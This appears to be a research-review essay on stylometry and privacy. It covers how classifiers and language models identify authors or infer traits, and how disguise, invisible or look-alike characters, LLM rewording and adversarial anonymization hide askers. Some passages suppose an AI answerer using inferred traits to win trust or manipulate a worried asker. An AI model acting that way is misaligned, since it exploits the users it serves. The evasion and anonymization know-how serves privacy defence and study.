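Stylometry mostly measures features too ordinary for writers to notice. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) used a list of 557 features, of which 403 are the frequencies of function words such as "the", "of" and "that". These words serve a grammatical role and carry little meaning. The other features include letters, digits, punctuation marks, common two- and three-letter sequences, parts of speech and average word length. Function words help identify a writer because people need them on every subject and rarely think about them.

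To turn these counts into a guess, a program measures every feature in texts by each candidate and adjusts for length, so each text becomes a row of numbers. It rescales the features so that very common words don't outweigh rare ones. A classifier then learns which weighting of the features best separates each candidate's texts from everyone else's. It applies the same weights to an unsigned text to score each candidate.

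The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) simulates a case inspired by a real lawsuit, in which a games company tried to unmask the author of an anonymous review. The simulation had 17 candidates, with about 6,500 words from each. Using function words alone, the classifier ranked the true author first with a probability of 18%, compared with 6% for a random guess. That is far from proof, but an employer could use it to decide whom to look at first.

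### Obfuscation, imitation and translation

Brennan and colleagues introduced the term adversarial stylometry for writing in a way meant to mislead this kind of analysis. They tested three tactics. Obfuscation means writing differently from usual, without aiming for a particular style. Imitation means copying another author's style. Round-trip translation uses software to translate a text into another language and back, in the hope of removing the writer's habits.

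They recruited 45 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person supplied at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing and then wrote two new pieces of about 500 words. In one, participants described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. In the other, participants read an excerpt from *The Road* and then described their day in the style of its author, Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour on average.

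When choosing among 40 candidates, the best classifier identified the author of about 82% of the undisguised samples. All three classifiers did roughly as well as random guessing on the disguised pieces, though the one with 557 features did slightly better than chance on obfuscation. Individual classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy. Many participants said afterwards that they had "dumbed down" their writing by using shorter sentences and plainer words.

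Somebody who did this to the warfarin message might send:

> My grandmother has no warfarin left after today. The pharmacy in Hawick is closed until Monday. Is it safe for her to miss some?

"Nan", "til" and the doubled question mark are gone, and the panic is less obvious, but the town, the drug and the grandmother are still there.

Brennan and colleagues considered translation a poor way to disguise style. In tests on an earlier group of 12 writers, translating text into one other language and back typically lowered the accuracy of two classifiers from about 65% to about 50%, and it garbled complicated sentences. After translation through German and Japanese, McCarthy's line about the things you put into your head being there forever began "You are dead, that there always is set".

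### Repeating the experiment with a control group

The original experiment had a flaw that made disguise look more effective than it was. It compared the classifier's accuracy on people's existing writing, where several samples from one person often shared a subject, with its accuracy on new essays about a different subject. The change of subject alone could have lowered its accuracy.

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, first reanalysed the original 45 writers' texts and again saw accuracy fall sharply, though not always to chance. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, which describes an earlier version of this work, a classifier with properly scaled features still attributed about 15% of the obfuscated essays correctly among 40 candidates, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

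They then repeated the experiment with new people, who all wrote about their neighbourhood. They randomly assigned 27 to the obfuscation group, 17 to the imitation group and 21 to a control group that was not asked to disguise anything. They also put the control group's essays through Google Translate. The table gives the percentage of essays that the 557-feature classifier (rebuilt with 552) attributed correctly.

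| Tactic | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 48.9 | 36.6 | 32.3 |
| Obfuscation | 29.4 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| Imitation | 34.5 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| Translation via Japanese | 34.8 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| Translation via German | 38.9 | 26.5 | 23.6 |
| Translation via German and Japanese | 39.7 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Both manual tactics again made writers harder to identify, but the size of the original effect did not hold up. Even undisguised essays on a set subject were hard to attribute, so a good part of the original drop in accuracy probably came from the change of subject. Imitation had worked better than obfuscation in 2012 but worked worse here, perhaps because McCarthy's style suits an account of somebody's day better than a description of their street. Translation, which Brennan and colleagues had dismissed,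 did nearly as well as imitation, though Google had replaced its translation system in the meantime.

The researchers averaged over 1,000 random sets of candidates, but they drew every set from the same few dozen people, so the exact percentages could easily change with other writers. The most modern attacker in the replication was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Neither study tested these disguises against anything like Claude Fable 5.2, which uses a writer's opinions and expertise as well as their style.

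Translation also handles hastily typed text poorly. The misspelling "optomistic" remained after translation into German and back, so a habitual misspelling could still help identify the writer. "Footbal" came back as "foot bales". Short sentences occasionally came back word for word. Using an online translator also gives the original text to another company, so the software would have to run on the asker's own machine.

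### Swapping words until a classifier fails

Automatic methods identify the few changes that most affect a classifier's decision. In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity* (2006), Kacmarcik and Gamon found that 14 changes per thousand words could shift the attribution of the disputed Federalist Papers from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. However, they changed only the word counts and did not have to produce readable text.

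Mutant-X, which Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, introduced, does produce a text. It needs a classifier that already recognises the author, and it treats the disguise as a search problem:

1. It makes several copies of the document and replaces about 5% of the words in each with words of similar meaning and sentiment.
2. It combines parts of some copies to make further versions.
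3. It scores every version on how far the classifier's confidence in the true author has dropped and how much of the meaning remains.
4. It keeps the best five and repeats, for up to 25 rounds, until the classifier names somebody else.

With five candidate authors, this cut the accuracy of the classifier guiding the search from 87% to 23%. The same disguised texts did not lower the accuracy of two other classifiers. One that used identical features but a different learning method scored 90% before and after, and one based on a neural network rose from 73% to 77%.

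Edits that make one classifier attribute a text to the wrong author can leave another classifier far from making the same mistake. Mutant-X stops editing as soon as it has fooled the classifier it has access to, and it leaves most of the style unchanged. It hardly changed the frequencies of punctuation, prepositions or words like "the", so any attacker that relied on those had almost the same evidence as before.

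An asker who tests a disguise against a classifier at home has the same problem, because the answerer may use a different classifier. Guiding the search with several classifiers at once helps somewhat, according to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*. But the survey also cites work, including *A Girl Has A Name, And It's* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022), in which attackers trained to expect disguise undid much of the protection. An answerer that knows the popular tools could run them on plenty of ordinary text and learn to recognize their output.

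The substitutions can also change a question's meaning. Mutant-X turned "If this is a fact" into "If this is a hunch", and "toolbox" into "wrench". An essay can still be understood after such changes, but a question about medicines might end up naming the wrong drug, since the words most similar to the name of one blood thinner probably include the names of others.

### Invisible characters and look-alike letters

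Some disguises keep every word and change only the computer codes behind the letters. Robert Dilworth, who began this line of work with *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025), inserts characters that take up no space on the screen. If one follows the "t" in "the", a person still sees "the", but a program that counts occurrences of the word no longer finds it.

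Dilworth (*StegoStylo*, 2026) tested this on the sentence "Privacy for the weak and transparency for the powerful." A standard authorship program compared the sentence with altered copies of itself and gave each copy a score between 0 and 1, where anything well above 0.5 means the same author. The score was 0.91 with two of the nine words altered, 0.22 with three, and zero with seven or more.

Dilworth (2026), in *Hijacking Text Heritage*, did much the same with look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "h". The disguise started to work once three of the sentence's eight words (37.5%) were altered. Dilworth treats this percentage as a rough benchmark and calculates that a 101-word text would need about 38 altered words. But the 33% threshold from the earlier paper was also three words, and a test on one short sentence can't show whether a longer text would need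 three altered words or dozens.

The bigger problem is that anyone can undo these changes. Cleaning software can delete invisible characters, and the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of look-alikes that a program can use to restore the ordinary letters. Dilworth's own literature review cites a study that found such swaps easy to detect and reverse, and adds that the plagiarism checker Turnitin seems to resist them. The swaps still work on software that nobody has prepared for them. In a benchmark described in the same review, look-alike letters reduced the performance of most detectors of AI-written text by 40.6% on average, though GPTZero lost only 0.3%.

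If the answerer can completely reverse a change to a question, the altered question carries as much information about the asker as the original.

Cleaning may not be necessary. An answerer has to work out the intended words to reply, and once it has them it also has the function words, the spelling and the sentence structure. If the characters keep it from recovering the words, it can't answer the question either. The characters might make a model worse at recognising the writer while it still understands the request, but Dilworth did not test for that. Even then, the model could rewrite the question in ordinary letters before looking for clues.

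### When the disguise itself stands out

Another drawback of invisible characters is that hardly anybody puts them in the middle of English words, so using many of them reveals to the answerer that the sender belongs to a very small group.

Ordinary word swaps can be conspicuous too. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tried to detect the output of Mutant-X and two tools that follow fixed rules, such as expanding contractions or splitting sentences. They used two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to measure how predictable each word was in context. The disguised texts contained more words that were hard to predict, and the best detectors reached an average F1 score of 0.87, even though only 10 to 15% of the texts in the data were disguised.

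People who disguise their writing by hand also tend to do it in similar ways, and researchers have used these similarities to detect disguised writing, including Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*. It is unclear how well such detectors would work on questions to an AI. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) reviewed studies of deceptive writing in general and concluded that deception leaves no stylistic trace that holds across subjects. A detector trained on essays about neighbourhoods might therefore fail on questions about medicines.

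When detection does work, it can greatly reduce the asker's anonymity. Suppose ten of the 10,000 staff at the hospital disguise their messages and the answerer can tell. The disguise then gives the answerer log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information about who is asking, which narrows the possible askers to ten before the answerer considers the rest of the message. The data processing inequality does not prevent this, because it applies to a sanitizer whose only input is the question, and here whether the sanitizer runs at all depends on who sent the question. If all 10,000 staff used the same disguise, its presence would reveal nothing about which of them was asking.

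### The effort of staying disguised

Disguising writing by hand needs no software, which matters to a whistleblower whose only computer belongs to their employer. But it takes time and some skill. Brennan and colleagues noticed that some participants did it badly, even though they were writing only two short pieces and were focused almost entirely on the task.

The same research group built Anonymouth, a program that compares a draft with other people's writing and suggests edits. Users had trouble following its advice when it tracked many features, so the developers cut them to nine measures, such as sentence length and readability. According to Wang and colleagues, the program is practically unusable on current operating systems because nobody has maintained it.

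A conversation with an AI is harder to disguise than an essay because every follow-up needs the same care, including those written when the person is tired or frightened. Style is largely habit, and habits return when attention slips. If someone has a 1 in 20 chance of forgetting the disguise in each message, the chance of at least one slip in 50 messages is about 92%. If all the messages come from one account, a single slip may be enough to show the answerer how the person normally writes.

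Disguise also gets weaker as the attacker collects more of a person's ordinary writing. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* describes an experiment in which paid strangers rewrote people's Yelp reviews. This lowered a classifier's accuracy among 40 candidates from 95% to 55%, still far above the 2.5% expected from guessing. The survey attributes this mainly to the classifier having nearly 15,000 words from each reviewer, about twice as many as in the 2012 study. Someone who starts disguising their questions after years of chatting normally on the same account may have already given the answerer far more text than that.

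## Having a language model reword the question

A program that rewords every message could keep up a disguise through a long conversation, when a person might get tired or forget. The asker types as usual, and a trusted language model, ideally running on the asker's own machine, rewords the message. Only the reworded version goes to the answerer.

Word-swapping tools like Mutant-X leave most of a text unchanged, whereas a language model rewrites the whole message in phrasing it learned in training, so the asker's misspellings, punctuation, sentence rhythm and favourite words should mostly disappear. An ideal model would produce the same restatement for everyone who asked the same thing, so the answerer could learn only what they asked.

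A reworded question can still reveal a lot about the asker. It has to keep the topic, and it usually also keeps the asker's assumptions, the order of their ideas and signs of how much they know about the subject.

### One question, reworded twice

Suppose a tenant types this:

> so landlords on his 3rd letter about the mould in our back bedroom, says its "lifestyle condensation" lol. its obviously the flat roof. do we HAVE to let his surveyor in or can we get our own damp guy first

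A light rewording corrects only the spelling and grammar:

> So, the landlord is on his third letter about the mould in our back bedroom and says it's "lifestyle condensation". It's obviously the flat roof. Do we have to let his surveyor in, or can we get our own damp guy first?

A heavy rewording restates the whole message in formal English:

> Our landlord has written three times about mould in a rear bedroom, attributing it to condensation caused by our lifestyle. We are certain that the flat roof is the cause. Must we admit the landlord's surveyor, or may we first commission an independent damp inspection?

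| Signal in the original | After light rewording | After heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Missing apostrophes and capitals, "lol" | Gone | Gone |
| "Obviously", "damp guy" | Still there | Gone |
| Short, blunt sentences | Still there | Mostly gone |
| British spelling of "mould" | Still there | Still there |
| Certainty that the roof is to blame | Still there | Still there |
| Order: the landlord's claim, the rebuttal, the question | Still there | Still there |
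| Knows about surveyors, unsure of tenants' rights | Still there | Still there |
| Rents, shares the home, is in a dispute | Still there | Still there |

The heavy version could have come from almost any tenant's solicitor, but the answerer can still infer that the asker probably lives in Britain, shares a rented home and has already decided who is right. It could use this to win the asker's trust by first agreeing about the roof.

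Real rewordings keep the same kinds of signal. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows a story opening that GPT-3.5 reworded under twelve instructions, from "plain language" to "academic". The narrator is struggling against leather straps on a chair. All twelve versions mention the straps, a squeak and the narrator's ability to twist from side to side, in that order, though the academic one calls this ability "limited torsional mobility of the torso". In an example from *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), a tweet and its machine paraphrase both place the writer on the way to an anthropology class in California.

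### How much of the style goes

*The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) reports that light rewording does little to hide a writer. Malik and Awan had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reword blog posts, work emails from the energy company Enron and Reuters news articles, all written before today's AI writing tools existed. They told the model either to correct only grammar and spelling (light rewording) or to rewrite for clarity and professionalism (heavy rewording).

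Two programs then tried to pick the author from a fixed list of candidates. The "surface" program counted short sequences of letters and words. The "deep" one, LUAR, is a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise authors. It depends heavily on word order; shuffling the words in each text cut its accuracy from 71% to about 21%. The table gives the percentage of texts each program attributed correctly before and after heavy rewording.

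| Texts | Candidates | Surface, before | Surface, after | LUAR, before | LUAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 50 | 81.0 | 42.5 | 81.5 | 15.0 |
| Work emails | 20 | 93.8 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 18.8 |
| News articles | 25 | 91.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 70.0 |

Light rewording lowered the surface program's accuracy by only 5 points on blogs and 3.7 on emails, and the drop on emails could have been due to chance. Heavy rewording cut LUAR's correct answers by more than three quarters on blogs and by almost as much on emails. Rewording by two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, had similar effects. Rewording removed most of what LUAR relied on even when the instructions were to preserve the author's voice.

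A model small enough for an ordinary laptop can therefore remove a lot of style signal. But heavy rewording made almost no difference to how well LUAR identified who wrote Reuters news articles. Each journalist covered a regular subject, so the subject identified the author even without the style. Subject can identify people who keep asking an AI about the same illness or lawsuit in much the same way.

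Malik and Awan also combined several messages from each of 20 bloggers. LUAR identified everyone from eight original messages per person, but its accuracy on reworded messages levelled off at around 50% as more were added. They take this as a sign that heavy rewording permanently removes part of a person's style, which seems right. But for someone trying to hide, 50% is still ten times the 5% expected from guessing.

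A determined answerer might also do better than 50%. Both programs had learned each author's style only from original texts, so they compared unedited writing with edited writing. An answerer that had samples of someone's writing could reword those too, with a similar model, and look for features of the person's style that remain.

### Familiar writers are still recognisable

Desai and colleagues tested rewording against much stronger models. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors without a list of candidates. The table gives the percentage they named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites. Six researchers contributed the private reviews, which are unpublished.

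| Texts | Opus 5.5, before | Opus 5.5, after | Argon, before | Argon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Research papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

After rewording, Opus 5.5 lost over 60% of its correct answers on private reviews, nearly 40% on Reddit and about a tenth on papers. Rewording helped the best-known writers least. Among 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it named 32 authors before rewording and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Desai and colleagues did not run this test with Claude Fable 5.2, which names far more writers from their original texts, so these results probably understate the current risk.

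The protection is only partial because Argon had instructions to keep the content, and frontier models rely on content much more than LUAR does. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 76% of the time from the full text. When it saw only the title and abstract and had to suggest two people who work on the problem, it included an author 53% of the time. With five keywords, the figure was 12%. A paper's claims can therefore identify its authors fairly often, even in an abstract.

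References to the writer's own work, which made reviewers much easier to name, can also remain after rewording. Desai and colleagues analysed the models' explanations for 5,000 conference reviews and found that Fable 5.2 more often mentioned technical reasoning or prior research when its answer was correct, and the general structure of a review when its answer was wrong.

Everyday rewording with language models may hide people better than Argon did. An AI-text detector had sorted the public reviews into human, mixed and AI, and Fable 5.2 named the writers of 45% of the "human" reviews but only 3.5% of the "AI" ones. But a model may have supplied the opinions in some of the "AI" reviews as well as the wording. A question has to keep what the asker wants to know, so rewording may hide askers less well than these figures suggest.

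### Traits survive better than names

Most askers have little public writing, so whether rewording hides their traits matters most to them. Sourati and colleagues tested this in a *Nature Human Behaviour* study published in August 2026. They used essays, social media posts, political speeches and other texts by people whose age, gender, politics or personality they knew. They trained simple classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on versions that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B or Gemini Pro had polished or rephrased.

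The classifiers' F1 scores fell by about 0.06 on average. Age was the hardest trait to recover after rewording. Its score dropped from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from random guessing. Gender fell from 0.69 to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so the classifiers kept nearly two thirds of their advantage over chance. They kept about 60% of it for political affiliation and personality.

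Rewording also made the classifiers more likely to guess that a writer was older, male or a Democrat, and to underestimate the writer's empathy. These errors give writers some protection, but an answerer that recognised the rewording model's style could learn to correct for them. The classifiers in this study had not been trained on reworded text.

According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting weakened the link between friend-related words and loyalty, and the one between future-focused words and age. Negative-emotion words were still linked to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed. This is a problem for anxious askers, since a faithful restatement of a worried question usually mentions the worry.

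Modern language models infer traits from content as well as word choice, and rewording does even less against them. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compared its own anonymization method with Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model. Dipper reworded 723 synthetic comments by invented people with known traits, and a stronger model, GLM-5, then guessed eight traits such as age, income and location. Rewording lowered GLM-5's accuracy from 62.0% to 53.8%. On 500 harder texts, where the personal information was in the context rather than in explicit identifiers, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 70.7%.

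The effect varied by trait. On the main set, accuracy for location fell from 47% to 30% and for gender from 88% to 72%, while accuracy for education rose from 65% to 72%. Some of the protection may have come from mistakes, because Dipper scored only 0.75 out of 1 for avoiding invented content. A paraphraser that changes the town in a question may hide where the asker lives, but it may also lead the AI to recommend the wrong hospital.

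### Some people get almost no protection

Rewording can work well on average but do nothing to hide a particular person. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, measured the effect separately for 25 people who wrote Yelp reviews, film reviews and blogs. They trained a neural network to recognise each person's writing, then had GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B paraphrase new texts to hide who wrote them.

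The networks' average F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after GPT-4's rewording and to 0.50 after Llama's. GPT-4 lowered the score for one Yelp reviewer from 0.85 to 0.05, which is close to complete protection, but the score for another stayed at 0.90. The score for one film reviewer stayed at 0.98 after GPT-4's rewording but fell to 0.47 after Llama's, so the result depends on the rewording model as well as the writer.

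Llama may have scored better on average because it changed more of what people said. Shokri and colleagues did not measure how much meaning either model preserved, so the result doesn't prove that smaller models make better sanitizers. Their statistical test found clear evidence of two groups, the well hidden and the barely hidden, only in Llama's rewordings. GPT-4's scores varied just as clearly, but they could have come from a single broad group.

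Rewording had failed to hide some authors, so Shokri and colleagues looked for the feature that most gave each of them away, such as dashes, exclamation marks or the word "example". They then told the model to use more or less of that feature while paraphrasing. They tested this against a simpler classifier that counted such features. With GPT-4 paraphrasing, the classifier's average score fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on blogs and from 0.58 to 0.51 on film reviews, but it still scored 0.97 on one film reviewer.

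Personal instructions like these require hundreds of samples of the asker's writing, which a sanitizer on the asker's computer could perhaps take from sent emails. The sanitizer could also use those samples to check whether rewording works for that person. Without this check, an asker cannot know whether they are more like the reviewer who dropped to 0.05 or the one who stayed at 0.90.

### Rewording again, or with advice

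Rewording a question again might remove traces of the asker that the first rewording left. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that texts moved away from the original author's style over successive paraphrases. For some authors, a substantial share of the texts ended up closer to the paraphrasing model's style than to the author's.

A second pass that reads only the first restatement cannot add information about the asker, because of the data processing inequality. But it can lose more of the question, and in the same experiment the content drifted along with the style. Repetition also doesn't remove facts that every pass keeps, so after five careful paraphrases the tenant's question would still mention the flat roof and the landlord's third letter.

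The model's own style is also easy to spot. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of texts where a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. An answerer would therefore often know that a model had reworded the question. As with other conspicuous disguises, this narrows down who is asking only if few people have their questions reworded.

Telling the model what to change works better than asking it to paraphrase. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent, built on GPT-4.1, that tries to identify who wrote a news article. It measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and range of words, compares them with profiles of known journalists, and explains which features point to the author. It then turns that explanation into instructions for rewriting the article,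 such as varying the sentence structure or replacing specialist terms.

In one test, the agent had to pick out a particular journalist's articles from a set, half of which other people had written. Its F1 score was 0.83 on the original articles, 0.76 after an ordinary paraphrase and 0.56 after a guided one. Zhang and Zhang consider the last figure close to random. They say ordinary paraphrasing is weak because it keeps the sentence structure and broader phrasing.

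In a harder test, the agent had to search for candidates itself. The true author was among its top three guesses for 15.6% of the original articles, 3.5% after ordinary paraphrasing and 1.2% after guided rewriting. Even ordinary paraphrasing may be enough against an attacker that seldom identifies the author of the original text.

The agent that supplied the advice was also the attacker in both tests. As with Mutant-X, its failure to identify an author doesn't guarantee that a different or stronger model would fail too. Some of its suggestions go beyond style, such as changing the themes that point to an author. A journalist can perhaps change an article's emphasis, but the tenant's question still has to mention the mould.

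## Removing personal clues from what the question says

A sanitizer can also edit the content itself, deleting details that point to the asker or making them less specific. Commercial redaction tools have done a simple version of this for years. They search for fixed categories of detail, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and miss many of the clues that a capable model uses.

### Why deleting names and places isn't enough

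*Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) describes an online comment whose writer found the "left shark thing" hilarious and had walked over to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, so a tool that searches for place names would find nothing to delete. But "left shark" was a dancer in a shark costume at the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, and anyone who knows this can infer that the writer lived there and was probably a student.

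Redaction tools can also remove too much and too little from the same text. In another example, a school principal in Cape Town praises Belgian beer and uses "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes". Azure Language Service, Microsoft's commercial tool, replaced "Belgian", "afternoon", "students" and "principal" with asterisks but did not remove "yebo". GPT-4 then made three guesses at the writer's location, and all three were South Africa.

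A tool that fails in this way can still get partial credit on the usual measure, which counts the sensitive words it deletes. Suppose someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. A tool that deletes only one of these facts scores about half, but the other fact still reveals the writer's age. Staab and colleagues therefore score a tool by whether a strong model can still infer the trait, so this tool would score zero.

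Current language models make a similar mistake even when told to protect privacy. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models book hotels, flights and meals for invented people whose private circumstances, such as diabetes or pregnancy, were in the model's memory. GPT-6.1 Sol never named the private trait, yet a second model that read its replies could infer it in 25.2% of cases. The figure was about 16% for Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One clue was a request for a mini-fridge to store temperature-sensitive medication.

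The test favored the second model by giving it three guesses at each of five replies, but Huang and colleagues subtracted the correct guesses it made when the first model knew nothing private. These messages went to hotels and colleagues rather than to an AI, but a sanitizer that deletes "diabetes" and keeps the mention of the fridge would fail in the same way. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that people often overestimate how well sanitization works, because attackers can use the context that remains.

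### Adversarial anonymization

Staab and colleagues proposed using a model's skill at inference to guide the editing. Their method, adversarial anonymization, works in rounds:

1. An inference model reads the text, guesses each trait on a list, and explains which clues it used.
2. An anonymizer model receives the text along with these guesses and explanations. It deletes the clues or makes them vaguer.
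3. The inference model attacks the edited text. It doesn't see earlier versions, so it has to use whatever clues are left.
4. The loop ends when the inference model can no longer infer the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

One model can do both jobs with different instructions. For the beer lover in Cape Town, GPT-4 changed "yebo" to "indeed" and "bottle stores" to "local stores", and cut a mention of coastal winds. When it guessed the location again, it named the United States, Canada and Australia.

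Later rounds of editing can deal with subtler clues. A 45-year-old's comment about high school mentioned Texas, Madonna and the late 1980s. GPT-4 first guessed an age of 43 to 45. The first edit removed all three clues. GPT-4 then guessed 38 to 42, partly because the writer still teased someone about the Spice Girls, so the second edit changed "the Spice Girls" to "popular bands".

The main experiment used 426 real Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each. The traits were age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of them from the original text, 66.3% after Azure's redaction, and 41.6% after five rounds of adversarial anonymization with GPT-4. The adversarially anonymized texts also scored higher than Azure's on a combined measure of readability, preserved meaning and overlap with the original wording.

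The average hides a large difference between precise and vague locations. The table gives the percentage of locations at each level of precision that GPT-4 still inferred correctly.

| Method | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 59.2 | 14.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4, one round | 61.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, two rounds | 46.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4, three rounds | 46.1 | 0 | 1.3 |

Editing removed nearly all clues to the writer's city because these are usually a few specific references, which an editor can cut. Clues to a country are more diffuse and so harder to remove. For anyone afraid of being named, hiding the city matters more. Knowing that someone lives in Glendale, which has about 250,000 people, provides about 15 bits of identifying information, while knowing that they live in the United States provides fewer than five.

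Without the inference model's explanations, five rounds of editing by GPT-4 protected people less and damaged the texts more than two rounds of the full method. After five rounds of each, the attacker's accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher without the explanations. An editor without them can miss revealing details that look harmless.

Staab and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate 200 anonymized samples, half from Azure and half from the first three rounds with GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's texts averaged 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's. GPT-4's score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, so the extra privacy came with some loss of meaning. The participants judged whether each text could replace the original in an online conversation, where a comment can still work without a detail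 that a medical question would need.

These models are now old. The GPT-4 version used as editor, inference model and final examiner dates from November 2023. Other strong models of the time mostly agreed with its judgments, though after the fifth round GPT-4 overestimated the protection from its own edits by about four points. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran the method with DeepSeek-V3.2 on a related set of texts, and the attacker's average accuracy fell from 65.0% to 36.5%. The loop therefore still works with a newer model, but neither test used an attacker as strong as Claude Fable 5.2.

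The loop is fairly cheap to run. Staab and colleagues put the cost at under 3.5 cents per comment per round at the prices of the time. In *Sanitization or Deception?*, Paudel, Mandal and colleagues told a model to attack and revise its own draft within a single reply, which gave similar protection while processing about a fifth as much text. Larger models make better anonymizers, but Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh have trained a small one to anonymize text on the asker's own machine.

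A bigger limitation for someone worried about manipulation is that the loop protects only the traits on its list. The eight traits in the experiment help to identify a person, but they do not include fear, loneliness or illness. An editor hiding a writer's age and city would not need to remove a sentence about panic attacks.

### When the topic suggests the answer

An attacker can sometimes guess correctly even when the text has no clue left for an editor to cut. Staab and colleagues describe texts about which shade of lipstick the writer likes to wear. The anonymizer had removed every mention of the writer's sex, but the attacker still correctly guessed "female". The researchers were unsure whether to count such a text as anonymized.

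An attacker can get surprisingly far without reading anything. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, wrote 97 questions about the private lives of 16 invented people. Answering each question about a person with the most common answer among the other 15 was right 52.7% of the time. He separates an attacker's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = L × R + G.

L is the share of questions that the text contains the answer to, R is the share of those answers that the attacker reads correctly, and G is the share of all questions that the attacker gets right by luck. Suppose a text answers 60% of the questions, and the attacker reads 90% of those answers correctly and correctly guesses half of the others. Its accuracy is 54% plus 20%, or 74%. If guesses are right half the time, the attacker would still have 50% accuracy after a sanitizer removed every clue.

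The 41.6% that remained in the Reddit experiment therefore can't all count as leakage. For example, some of the correct country guesses probably came from defaulting to "United States", which is a sensible guess for someone writing in English on Reddit.

Anonymization is hardest to judge for traits with few possible values. In the rerun by Shen and colleagues, adversarial anonymization cut the attacker's accuracy for place of birth from 54.9% to 9.9%, but for gender only from 89.0% to 74.8%. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* describes anonymization as especially weak for traits like gender and income level, because the attacker can still put every text into one of a few categories.

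Unlike a guess made without reading the text, the lipstick guess relies on the question's topic. Before reading the question, the answerer might think a man and a woman equally likely to be asking. If 90% of the people who ask about lipstick shades are women, the topic lowers the answerer's uncertainty about the asker's sex from 1 bit to about 0.47. That is a leak under the definition of identifying signal used here, but the asker can't remove it, since a question about lipstick has to mention lipstick. A man who asks the same question is better hidden than he was before, because the answerer will probably take him for a woman.

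Paudel and colleagues handle this by grouping texts by topic, estimating how well an attacker could guess each trait from the topic alone, and counting only the improvement over that guess. If four in five people writing about a topic are women and the attacker guesses their sex correctly four times in five, the score is zero. This is a fair way to judge a sanitizer, which shouldn't be penalized for keeping the topic. But it understates the asker's exposure, because a manipulative answerer can act on a likely guess even if it comes from the topic alone.

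### Planting false clues

A sanitizer can also add false clues instead of removing true ones. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same loop as adversarial anonymization but gives the editor a false value of the trait to suggest. For example, the editor might add hints of a low income to a text by somebody on a middle income. The loop stops as soon as the inference model gets the trait wrong, which took one round for more than 80% of texts.

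On 525 synthetic conversations, this method cut the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, while removing clues by adversarial anonymization cut it only to 43.2%. The 7.2% comes from a test in which Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, seems to have done both the rewriting and the final attack. When other models did the rewriting, the attacker's accuracy was between 13.5% and 15.4%, still far lower than after adversarial anonymization.

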